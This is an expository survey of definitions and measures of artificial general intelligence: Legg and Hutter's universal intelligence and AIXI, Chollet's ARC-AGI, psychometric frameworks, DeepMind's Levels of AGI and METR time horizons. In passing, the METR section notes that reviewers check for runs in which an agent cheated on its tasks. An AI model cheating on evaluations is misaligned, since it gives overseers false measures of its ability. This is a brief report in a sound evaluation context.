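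A different approach keeps the old words and crosses them. Ban (2017), in *Types of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a name for systems more general than Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but short of a human, and proposed five classes:

| Class | What puts a system there | Ban's example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak narrow | Does one thing and can't learn to do it better | Pocket calculator |
| Strong narrow | Learns within one field | Siri |
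| Weak general | Learns many things and carries skills across, but is below human level in some | DeepMind's learning systems |
| Strong general | Can learn anything, as capably as a healthy person | None yet |
| Super AI | Beyond any human | None yet |

Ban illustrates the step from narrow to general with baking. An assistant learns to write its own cake recipe, and someone then asks it for brownies. The assistant is still narrow if it has to learn everything from scratch, but general, though perhaps weakly so, if it applies what it knows about cakes. This improves on the single pair of terms because it gives intermediate systems a place and provides a rough test for which systems belong there. Metaculus's forecasting question about "weakly general" AI uses a similar compound term.

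"Strong" changes meaning partway down the table. Among narrow systems it means that the system learns, and among general ones that it is as capable as a person. Neither is the same as performing well, so a chess program with entirely handwritten rules would be weak narrow AI even if it beat the world champion. Ban's weak general class covers anything from the intelligence of a worm or a mouse to systems that are superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, which puts a mouse and a model that proves new theorems in the same class. Ban also reserves recursive self-improvement for the top class, which leaves no place for a program that is good at improving AI software but not much else.

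Shortform reports that software engineers also solve this by dividing AI into narrow, general and strong. This reserves "strong" for systems beyond AGI, but it conflicts with IBM's use of "strong AI" and "AGI" as synonyms.

More recently, people have tried to replace or qualify "AGI" itself, arguing that a listener can't tell whether it means something like today's language models or a superintelligence. Suggestions from writers on AI safety include "parahuman AGI", "sapient AI", "artificial open learning agent" and "REAL AGI", in which REAL stands for a reflexive entity with agency and learning. The last is close to the title that Goertzel rejected. Most of these names are meant to describe a system that keeps learning after its training and acts on its own goals, which is a useful distinction that "AGI" doesn't make. But "sapient" and its rival "sentient" bring back the question about minds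 that "AGI" left out, and people can use a new name as loosely as the old one.

The most precise suggestion is to replace the single name with a list of the features that matter in each case, such as whether a system can act without prompting, retrain itself or obtain more computing power. Two people using the same list would at least know what they disagreed about. But they would have to repeat the list every time, and people wanted a word like "AGI" to avoid doing that.

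## Definitions of general intelligence

Anyone who defines general intelligence has to decide whether it means being able to do many things or being able to learn them. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) asks whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may adapt to new situations quickly, but makes mistakes that an adult would know to avoid. Similarly, one AI system might already be able to do a thousand jobs, while another can do none but could learn any of them in a week. People might reasonably call either one general. Four detailed definitions treat these two systems differently.

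### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter informally defined intelligence as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they described every task as an exchange of signals. The agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Always guessing one head works best if the coins are fair, but an intelligent player would notice if they weren't.

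The formula adds up the agent's results in every environment:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- **π** is the agent, meaning a rule that gives its next action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- **μ** is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward on offer is never more than 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
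- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on a particular computer, called the reference machine.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.
- **Υ(π)** is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest programs of one, two and three bits. Their weights would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that gets a perfect 1 in the simplest environment and 0 in the others scores 0.5. A generalist that gets 0.6 in each environment scores slightly more, 0.6 × 0.875 = 0.525.

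The specialist did fairly well here because its one environment was the simplest. If it had mastered only the most complex one, it would have scored only 0.125. Deep Blue also scores low, because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked, because that program learns at least a little in almost every environment.

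They gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 will predict 10. A complicated formula also fits those four numbers and predicts 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. However, equal positive weights on infinitely many environments can't add up to a finite total, so some unequal weighting is unavoidable and a critic needs to propose a better one.

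Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no general method can find K(μ). To show that a program is the shortest that does the job, you have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may run forever, and no procedure can always tell which ones will. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They compared it to defining randomness. If a random sequence were defined as one that passed a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a sequence with a regular pattern that passed them all.

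For a practical test, they suggested trying the agent in a large sample of environments and replacing K with a computable measure of complexity that also counts running time. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, took up this problem and warned that building such a test "is not straightforward".

### AIXI, the ideal agent

Hutter had already defined AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. It begins by treating every computable environment as a possible description of its world, with simpler ones more probable. After each observation, it raises the probability of environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It then works out everything that might follow from each available action and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It explores only when it expects to gain from what it learns.

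AIXI starts out knowing nothing about its particular world. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, stress that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a language model's architecture and training procedure, not with the trained model. For a fair comparison with a trained model, AIXI would first need the same training data. A specialised model might still do better on a particular set of benchmarks, but AIXI would eventually overtake it as the set became broader.

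No computer can run AIXI, because it also relies on K. Some programs approximate it, but the simplest ones need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence.

Legg and Hutter's measure counts both present ability and learning, because it adds up reward from the agent's first action onwards. They describe one agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, and another that earns 0.2 per turn while it explores for 80 turns, then earns 1.0 per turn. The first agent is ahead after 100 turns, with a total of about 90 to the second's 36, but after 1,000 turns it is behind, with about 900 to 936. Which agent does better therefore depends on how soon the reward has to come, and in the formula this depends on how each environment spreads its limited reward over time.

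Learning raises an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure only through the reward it brings, so an agent with the right answers built in would score higher than one that had to learn them. An enormous table of precomputed actions could score almost as well as AIXI. Legg and Hutter said they didn't care how such a machine worked inside, because anything that succeeds in so many environments is powerful. They answered Searle's Chinese room argument in the same way, saying that understanding matters only if it affects what the system can do.

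The definition also places no limits on how an agent works internally. A program that rewrites its own code halfway through counts as one agent throughout, and its score includes whatever it gains by the rewriting. AIXI is a poor model of such a program, though. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI isn't computable, so none of the computable environments it considers can contain it, and it can't reason about itself as part of the world.

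### The choice of reference machine

The most damaging criticism of the measure comes from a paper that Hutter himself co-wrote. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that an agent's score depends heavily on the reference machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. Suppose a different machine needs one more bit each for the second and third environments in the three-environment example. Their weights fall to 0.125 and 0.0625. The specialist still scores 0.5, but the generalist now scores 0.4125 and loses, although neither agent has changed.

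Leike and Hutter proved that the choice of reference machine can change scores almost arbitrarily. They imagined an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A suitable reference machine gives this environment about half of all the weight. An AIXI built on that machine will follow the policy as long as it brings in some reward, so it will never learn that it could have departed from the policy without losing all future reward. In a game of predicting the next 0 or 1, it could be stuck with a policy that gets only every third digit right, which is worse than guessing at random. An AIXI of this kind can score close to the minimum on an ordinary reference machine, while an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to favor it.

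A bad choice can also keep AIXI from ever converging on the best actions in its actual environment, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes.

Nobody would choose such a strange machine in practice. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple reference machines would barely change the ranking of highly intelligent agents. This is plausible but hard to make precise. An attempt to identify the most natural machine failed. Leike and Hutter point out that if the machine must be simple relative to another machine, that other machine still has to be chosen. Requiring simplicity might not even exclude the bad cases, because Leike and Hutter's method needs only a short program to make an ordinary machine favour a short policy such as "do nothing".

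The measure is still useful as a precise definition of general intelligence, but much less useful for deciding whether a particular model is as intelligent as a person. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well a person would score, and suspected that the score might not be especially high, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory information. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection that average performance across all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours.

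### Chollet's efficiency of learning

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He thought that measuring performance was the wrong approach. Efficiency in this sense depends on four things: the scope of the tasks, how far each task requires the system to generalise beyond what it has met before, the knowledge built into the system (its "priors"), and its experience. A system is more intelligent if it can master tasks that require more generalisation with less built-in knowledge and experience.

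Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. If two people reach the same chess rating, one after ten years of study and the other after a month, the second is much more intelligent under this definition, at least if they started with the same knowledge. Similarly, a developer can give a model almost any skill with enough training data, so having the skill is little evidence of how well the model could learn something else. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) quotes Chollet as calling intelligence "a process" and skill its output.

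Under Chollet's definition, intelligence therefore depends on what a system can learn, not on what it already knows. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that a system could beat an educated adult at knowledge-heavy tasks and still score near the bottom on unfamiliar reasoning problems.

Legg and Hutter argued that efficiency does not belong in a definition of intelligence. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they said, we wouldn't think it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against counting computing power or brain size, but it's less effective against Chollet's definition, which is mainly about how much experience a system needs to learn new skills. Learning quickly from experience also raises an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's own measure.

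The first two versions of ARC-AGI consist of puzzles with small grids of coloured squares. The test-taker sees a few examples of a grid before and after some change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues designed the puzzles to be easy for people but hard to solve by memory or by trying every possibility. After some systems beat the first version with a great deal of computing power, Chollet's team made a harder one, ARC-AGI-2. The best entry in its 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles.

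ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with the unfamiliar games described earlier and measures efficiency directly. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, defines efficiency as the number of moves a player needs to complete a game they have never seen before. A system beats the test if it is at least as efficient as people, averaged over all the private games. GPT-6.2 Astra appears to meet that standard in the harness that preserves its reasoning, but no model has met it in the standard harness.

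Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a model learns as efficiently as a person in Chollet's full sense, because the test counts moves only from the start of the game. The model's training is experience too, and it involved far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. A person who had practised thousands of similar games would also need fewer moves. The count also omits the computation the model uses to choose its moves. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

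A more basic objection is that the tests may only measure how good a system is at one kind of abstract puzzle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises this possibility, and *On a measure of intelligence* doubts whether "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" is just a matter of acquiring skills efficiently. Chollet's defenders can reply that the first problem is with the tests, not the definition, and that the tests have changed. A program that could only solve coloured-grid puzzles would do badly at the newer games, where it has to discover the goal. Success at these games is therefore some evidence of breadth, but both formats are still abstract visual puzzles. ARC-AGI doesn't test anything like learning to run a small business, which would also be acquiring a skill.

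### Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines an AGI as an AI with at least "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To specify which abilities this includes, the paper uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities. The theory draws on decades of human test results to sort mental skills into broad abilities, each made up of narrower ones.

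"A Definition of AGI" (2025) divides general intelligence into ten abilities: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing, and speed. Each is worth up to 10% of the total, and a system that scored 100% would be an AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information after a session ends.

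The score mostly reflects what a system can do when tested. It measures learning mainly through on-the-spot reasoning about unfamiliar problems and through memory storage. A system could therefore score 90% without being able to retain what it learned on the job from one day to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues warned that a total can hide a serious weakness of this kind, so it's better to look at the ten separate scores.

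Burnell and colleagues make a more serious complaint, arguing that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including those by Chollet and by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. The phrase "well-educated adult" suggests a human standard, but without good human results on the same tasks we can't tell how many well-educated adults would reach 100%. In defence of Hendrycks and colleagues, their categories come from tests that people have taken for decades, and they scored real models, including GPT-5. Those scores are rough, but they may be more useful than a better procedure that nobody has carried out.

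The definition also doesn't specify whether general intelligence requires initiative. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that neither the psychometric definitions nor Chollet's makes clear whether a system that does well on the tasks it is given, but never chooses its own, would count as AGI.

### DeepMind's cognitive framework

Burnell and colleagues' own proposal divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

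- **Perception:** taking in and processing information from the senses.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech or actions.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters.
- **Learning:** acquiring knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting impulses and switching between ideas.

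The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of these to work together. The framework covers only what a system can accomplish, regardless of how.

This list focuses less on school subjects than Hendrycks and colleagues' does. Mathematics isn't a separate faculty, and general knowledge is part of memory. Attention, metacognition and social cognition each have their own heading. Speed isn't a faculty because it depends partly on hardware, although Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it separately.

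They propose testing a system in three stages:

1. The system attempts a wide range of tasks for each faculty. The tasks are private, so that it can't have seen the answers in training, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results.
2. A large sample of people attempt the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. The sample represents the adult population with at least a secondary education.
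3. For each faculty, the evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. These ten percentages form its cognitive profile.

There is no overall score. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks, while one above the median in all ten would probably do well in many. The second standard is demanding, and a system that met it would have fewer weak spots than most people. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten. They are related, so the true figure must be higher, but it can't be more than half, because half of all people are below the median in any one faculty.

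Learning is one of the ten faculties and includes learning from rewards, from watching others and from practice. A model that learned nothing after its training but did everything else superbly would have a very low percentage for learning and high percentages for the other nine faculties. This profile is more informative than a single total, but only if evaluators can measure learning. Burnell and colleagues report large gaps in the available benchmarks for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. They show profiles only for hypothetical systems.

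One recommendation is to test the whole system, including its harness, because that is what people use. This can change what a test measures. For instance, if a system can search the internet during a history quiz, the quiz no longer tests its memory. Giving the human sample the same tools makes the comparison fair, but it then compares search ability rather than memory.

Human faculties may also be the wrong way to divide up a machine's abilities. Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition probably won't matter for AI, and that AI systems already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lasers. They also say that researchers still need to show how a weakness in each faculty affects real-world work. They reply that the framework is a starting point, and that a system that lags behind people in any of the ten faculties clearly can't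 match the generality of human intelligence. That is a good reason to use the framework to decide whether a system is human-level, but not to predict its effects. For deployment decisions, they recommend also testing systems on the actual work.

### Is there one general factor?

Psychologists often use "general intelligence" in a narrower sense. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single factor, *g*, explains this pattern. In people, the strongest common factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores. Researchers still dispute whether it's a real mental capacity or only a convenient summary of the scores.

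Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a similar factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. The data covered 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, but only 42% of the possible scores were available. Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If every test ranked the models the same way and by similar margins, one combination would account for almost all of the variation.

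All 28 correlations between eight of the benchmarks were positive, with an average of 0.82. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. A single factor explained 90% of the variation among these models. Some of this was because newer models are better at everything, but the factor still explained 77% after Krakauer removed the trend over time.

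The "fall" in the title is the drop in the share of variation the factor explained, from 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer thinks that developers had all been taking the same approach, building larger models, and then began to specialise. That may be right, but there were only seven models in each period. Some scores were also getting close to the maximum, where a test can no longer distinguish between models, and this could weaken the correlations without any specialisation.

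Krakauer also suggests that a second factor appeared after September 2024, separating models that reason at length from those that rely on recall. This is even less certain, because it is based on four models, too few for a significance test, and tests on the larger samples supported only one factor.

A further argument for specialisation relies on negative correlations that the method of analysis tends to produce by itself. After removing the general factor, Krakauer found that most of the remaining correlations between benchmarks were negative, averaging −0.24, and interpreted this as evidence of trade-offs between abilities. But the five benchmarks contributed almost equally to the general factor, so removing it leaves scores that roughly cancel out for each model. A model above average on one test then has to be below average on others. With five tests, this effect alone produces an average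 correlation of about −0.25. The specific pairings may still be meaningful, since mathematics was paired with science, and arithmetic with programming.

On these benchmarks, one factor explained most of the difference between models up to 2025. This doesn't show that any of the models was generally intelligent in the sense of having the full range of human abilities. The factor depends on how models differ, so it can't reveal an ability they all lack. If every model scores zero on a test of long-term memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, the test has no effect on the factor.

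A strong general factor also does not show that the models are good at learning. In an earlier study of 591 models, which Krakauer discusses, Ilić and Gignac found that a general factor explained about 66% of the variation in scores. They proposed calling it "artificial general achievement" instead of intelligence, because the scores seemed to reflect knowledge the models had already acquired, and they found little evidence that the models could reason through new problems.

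## Performance, task breadth and task length

A definition of AGI divides systems into those that meet it and those that don't. This isn't much help while every system falls short, because some fall short by far more than others. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, proposed a scale instead. All of them worked at Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg was one of them. Their scale rates a system's performance, compared with people's, separately from its generality, or range of tasks. (They also proposed a separate scale for autonomy.)

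### The Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues began with nine existing ideas of what AGI is. These included the Turing test, Searle's strong AI, and a proposal to give an AI $100,000 and see whether it could turn the money into $1 million. From these they drew six principles for a good definition:

1. It should concern what a system can do, not how. Whether the system thinks like a person or is conscious doesn't matter.
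2. It should require both generality and performance. A chatbot that will attempt anything but often gets it wrong doesn't qualify.
3. It should cover cognitive tasks, not physical ones. A system doesn't need a robot body, but it does need to be able to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help.
4. It should depend on potential, not deployment. A system that can do a job qualifies even if the law stops anyone from using it.
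5. It should rest on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are harder to score than an exam.
6. It should mark stages on the way to AGI, not just an endpoint.

Testing a system's potential on realistic tasks is hard because much of what makes a job realistic, such as colleagues, customers and months of background, is present only after deployment.

The scale has six levels, with separate columns for narrow and general systems:

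| Level | Standard | Narrow example | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The grammar checker Grammarly | None |
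| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

From Competent upwards, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For example, a system's English essays are compared only with those of people fluent in English. A general system is rated at the highest level it reaches on most tasks, and it may do better or worse on the rest. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated the leading language models as Emerging AGI, judging them Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics.

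AI systems' ratings on this scale have hardly changed since. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) noted that the systems of about 2024 were still Emerging (Level 1). In 2026 Genewein and colleagues, including two creators of the original scale, wrote that AI models were already superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for Competent AGI. Their examples of what AI had done by then include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Models had thus gone from unreliable mathematics to research mathematics while remaining at Level 1, so the level alone did not show this progress.

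The scale is more useful for explaining why people disagree about AGI, because Morris and colleagues place several well-known definitions at different levels. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models were already AGI because of the range of things they could do, which corresponds to Emerging AGI. Legg's own early definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, corresponds to Competent AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match with Virtuoso AGI. Someone using the first definition could say AGI had arrived three levels before someone using the last.

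However, an evaluator would need a list of tasks to apply the scale strictly, and the scale doesn't include one. Morris and colleagues call their own placements approximate and say that a clear-cut rating would require a standard benchmark. "Most tasks" is also a loose requirement. If "most" just means more than half, a system could meet it while failing completely at nearly half of the tasks.

### Degrees of generality

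Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object to having only two columns. They argue that generality comes in degrees, and that anyone forecasting what an agent will do to the world needs to know how general it is. They propose five grades, plus a zero for systems that can't do anything:

- **G.1:** one task, such as a single game. They put AlphaGo here.
- **G.2:** a set of closely related tasks. Their example is Waymo's self-driving car, which has to plan routes, avoid obstacles and obey traffic rules.
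- **G.3:** several domains that call on different abilities, such as language and logic. They put both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet here.
- **G.4:** the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** all of them.

The grade is meant to help regulators. A fault in a narrow system will probably stay within one industry, where that industry's own rules may be enough to deal with it, but a fault in a general system can appear in many industries at once.

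This objection to the table is fair, but Morris and colleagues had already defined generality as a matter of degree. They defined it as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a chosen level of performance, then recorded it in only two columns. The five grades divide breadth more finely but set no fixed level of performance, and breadth means little without one. G.1 and G.2 require mastery, but from G.3 upwards a system only has to "operate successfully". ChatGPT-3.5 could chat about almost anything but was often wrong, yet it outranks a car that drives itself through a city. It also gets the same grade as a later model that can use a web browser and carry out longer plans.

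### Two systems with the same average

Suppose an evaluator could place two systems among skilled adults on five kinds of work. The figures here are invented, and each is a percentile:

| Work | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60 | 99 |
| Programming | 60 | 99 |
| Report writing | 60 | 90 |
| Choosing research projects | 60 | 10 |
| Learning an unfamiliar job | 60 | 2 |
| **Average** | **60** | **60** |

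The average can't help a company choose between A, which is better at running an office, and B, which is better at proofs.

A single level does no better, because System B's classification depends on how the evaluator reads one requirement. System A is Competent at everything, so it is Competent AGI. System B reaches at least the 90th percentile on three of the five kinds of work, which is most of them, so a literal reading of the rule makes it Expert and ranks it above A. But the general column also requires the ability to learn new skills, and B can hardly learn at all, so a strict evaluator would conclude that B isn't an AGI of any level.

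Counting tasks at a stated threshold is more informative. At the 50th percentile, A qualifies on five kinds of work and B on three. At the 90th, A qualifies on none and B still qualifies on three, so which system is broader depends on the threshold. Morris and colleagues recommend something similar for real systems, asking developers to publish the mix of levels in each model's documentation. That is probably the most useful suggestion in their paper, although it means giving up a single, memorable label.

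### Fixing the human comparison in time

All these percentiles depend on which people the evaluator compares the system with. Genewein and colleagues define AGI as a system at roughly median human level on most cognitive tasks and equate this with Competent AGI, but the two standards differ. The median adult can't draft a contract or translate Portuguese, while Competent AGI would have to do these as well as the median lawyer and the median Portuguese translator. A system that did this across most fields would have a wider range of skills than any person, and might deserve the name "superintelligence" more than "human-level".

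Genewein and colleagues set a much higher standard for ASI. An ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010, and it would finish at least ten times faster. With 20,000 experts, that would mean outperforming 200,000 person-years of skilled work in a year or less. The ASI would have to do this on virtually every kind of task, so AlphaFold doesn't qualify, no matter how well it predicts protein structures.

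The experts are limited to the technology of 2010 because people can do more with better tools. A mathematician can do more with a computer than with a slide rule, and more still with an AI agent. If the comparison group could use whatever tools exist at the time, people could match any ASI by building one and asking it for the answer, so no machine could ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues assume that experts with 2010 technology couldn't build an ASI within their ten years.

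The same problem affects lower levels. A model that writes software as well as the median programmer would be rated Competent. Suppose most programmers adopt AI agents the next year and produce much better software, while the model stays the same. If the evaluator tests a new group of programmers with their new tools, the model drops to Emerging. That might be the right answer for an employer deciding whether to replace a programmer, but not for somebody who wants to know whether the model has changed. A rating needs to specify which people the model was compared with, what tools they used and the year.

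Genewein and colleagues considered defining ASI as a system that does equally well with or without help from a large group of people. This definition would need no date, but they thought it might be much harder to meet, since people might still contribute something long after machines had overtaken them.

The ASI threshold is a thought experiment, because nobody can assemble 20,000 experts and take away everything invented since 2010. The closest real evidence comes from problems that a whole field has already worked on for decades. An AI that solves one of these beats the field on that problem, but this is little evidence that it would do so on virtually all the others.

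### Time horizons

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time, avoids percentiles altogether. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. Collect self-contained tasks that a computer can score. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. Pay skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so one person who takes an hour and another who takes four hours make it a two-hour task. Where METR lacks reliable timings, it uses estimates.
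3. Run the AI agent six times on every task, with a limit on how much it can do. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. Fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of the task's length:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *p* is the agent's chance of success, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the time horizon. If *h* is two hours and β is 0.7, the agent succeeds on about 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. An 80% success rate would require tasks of about half an hour.

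A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person about two hours, which the agent usually finishes several times faster. The agent's chance of success varies among tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a short task doesn't make it a longer one, so a thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks.

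*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest figures. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, which would be a tenfold increase in a year. The best public models now reach 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025.

#### What METR can no longer measure

The new tasks were necessary because models could already do nearly all the old ones, and METR needs many tasks on both sides of the 50% point to locate it. In January, METR had already enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of those took people eight hours or more (METR, 2026). In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

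Small statistical decisions matter more because there are so few long tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that it had corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed those of older models less.

Longer tasks help, but timing them is slow because a single attempt can take a person most of a week. Cotra notes that long tasks are more likely than short ones to have guessed lengths. Human performance is also becoming less useful as a standard. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

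METR has started to include some work that a computer can't mark, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found improvement on hard-to-score tasks too, but the 27-hour figure applies only to tasks with checkable answers. It doesn't mean that a model can do any three days of a researcher's work.

#### How much to trust the number

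The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's task lengths were off by as much as people's times typically differ from one another, every horizon could be 2.3 times too long or too short.

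METR's estimates of how long tasks take people have two known biases, which work in opposite directions. METR averages only successful attempts, so it leaves out people who worked for hours and then failed. Counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler. But METR thinks its times are probably too long for an expert in the relevant job, because the people it hires start each task without prior context. An employee who knows the software might fix in twenty minutes what takes a contractor two hours. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new hire than by an experienced employee.

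A steadily doubling time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean steady progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Above that range, difficulty rises with length much as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Time horizons have real units, which most benchmarks lack, but they still don't provide the equal steps of ability that Lewis found missing.

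A 50% success rate is also not enough for most jobs. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) compared the 80% horizon with the 50% horizon. If an agent were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for models from GPT-4 onwards it is about a fifth. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours can therefore manage only about three hours at 80% reliability. On very long tasks, however, its success rate falls more slowly than a constant risk would imply. This pattern barely changed while the 50% horizon grew 240-fold, from GPT-4's four minutes to Mythos's 16 hours.

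People's success rates fall even more slowly. Mineault and colleagues put the human ratio at 0.04 and conclude that people are much better at recovering from their mistakes. That may be true, but the ratio is weak evidence for it because it comes from a curve drawn through two points. METR's contractors succeeded on about half of 90-minute tasks and about a fifth of 16-hour ones. The same curve implies that they would fail one in five tasks lasting under four minutes, which is hard to believe of skilled professionals.

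If only a fifth of people finish a "16-hour task", the 16 hours is the time taken by those who succeeded. By METR's measure, the contractors' 50% time horizon was about 90 minutes. A model that finishes half of the 16-hour tasks is therefore well ahead of the typical person METR hired, at least on that kind of work.

### Why abilities are uneven

Real systems look more like System B than System A. In one small example, Mineault and colleagues asked three leading models of late 2025 to write a web page for practising chess puzzles in which White can win in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code, including a board with draggable pieces, but often included impossible positions. In one, it was White's turn although Black was already in check. Claude had loaded software libraries that could have tested each position, but it didn't change its approach even after repeated feedback.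 Mineault and colleagues concede that newer models may well get this right, but argue that a person who could write that code would have checked the puzzles.

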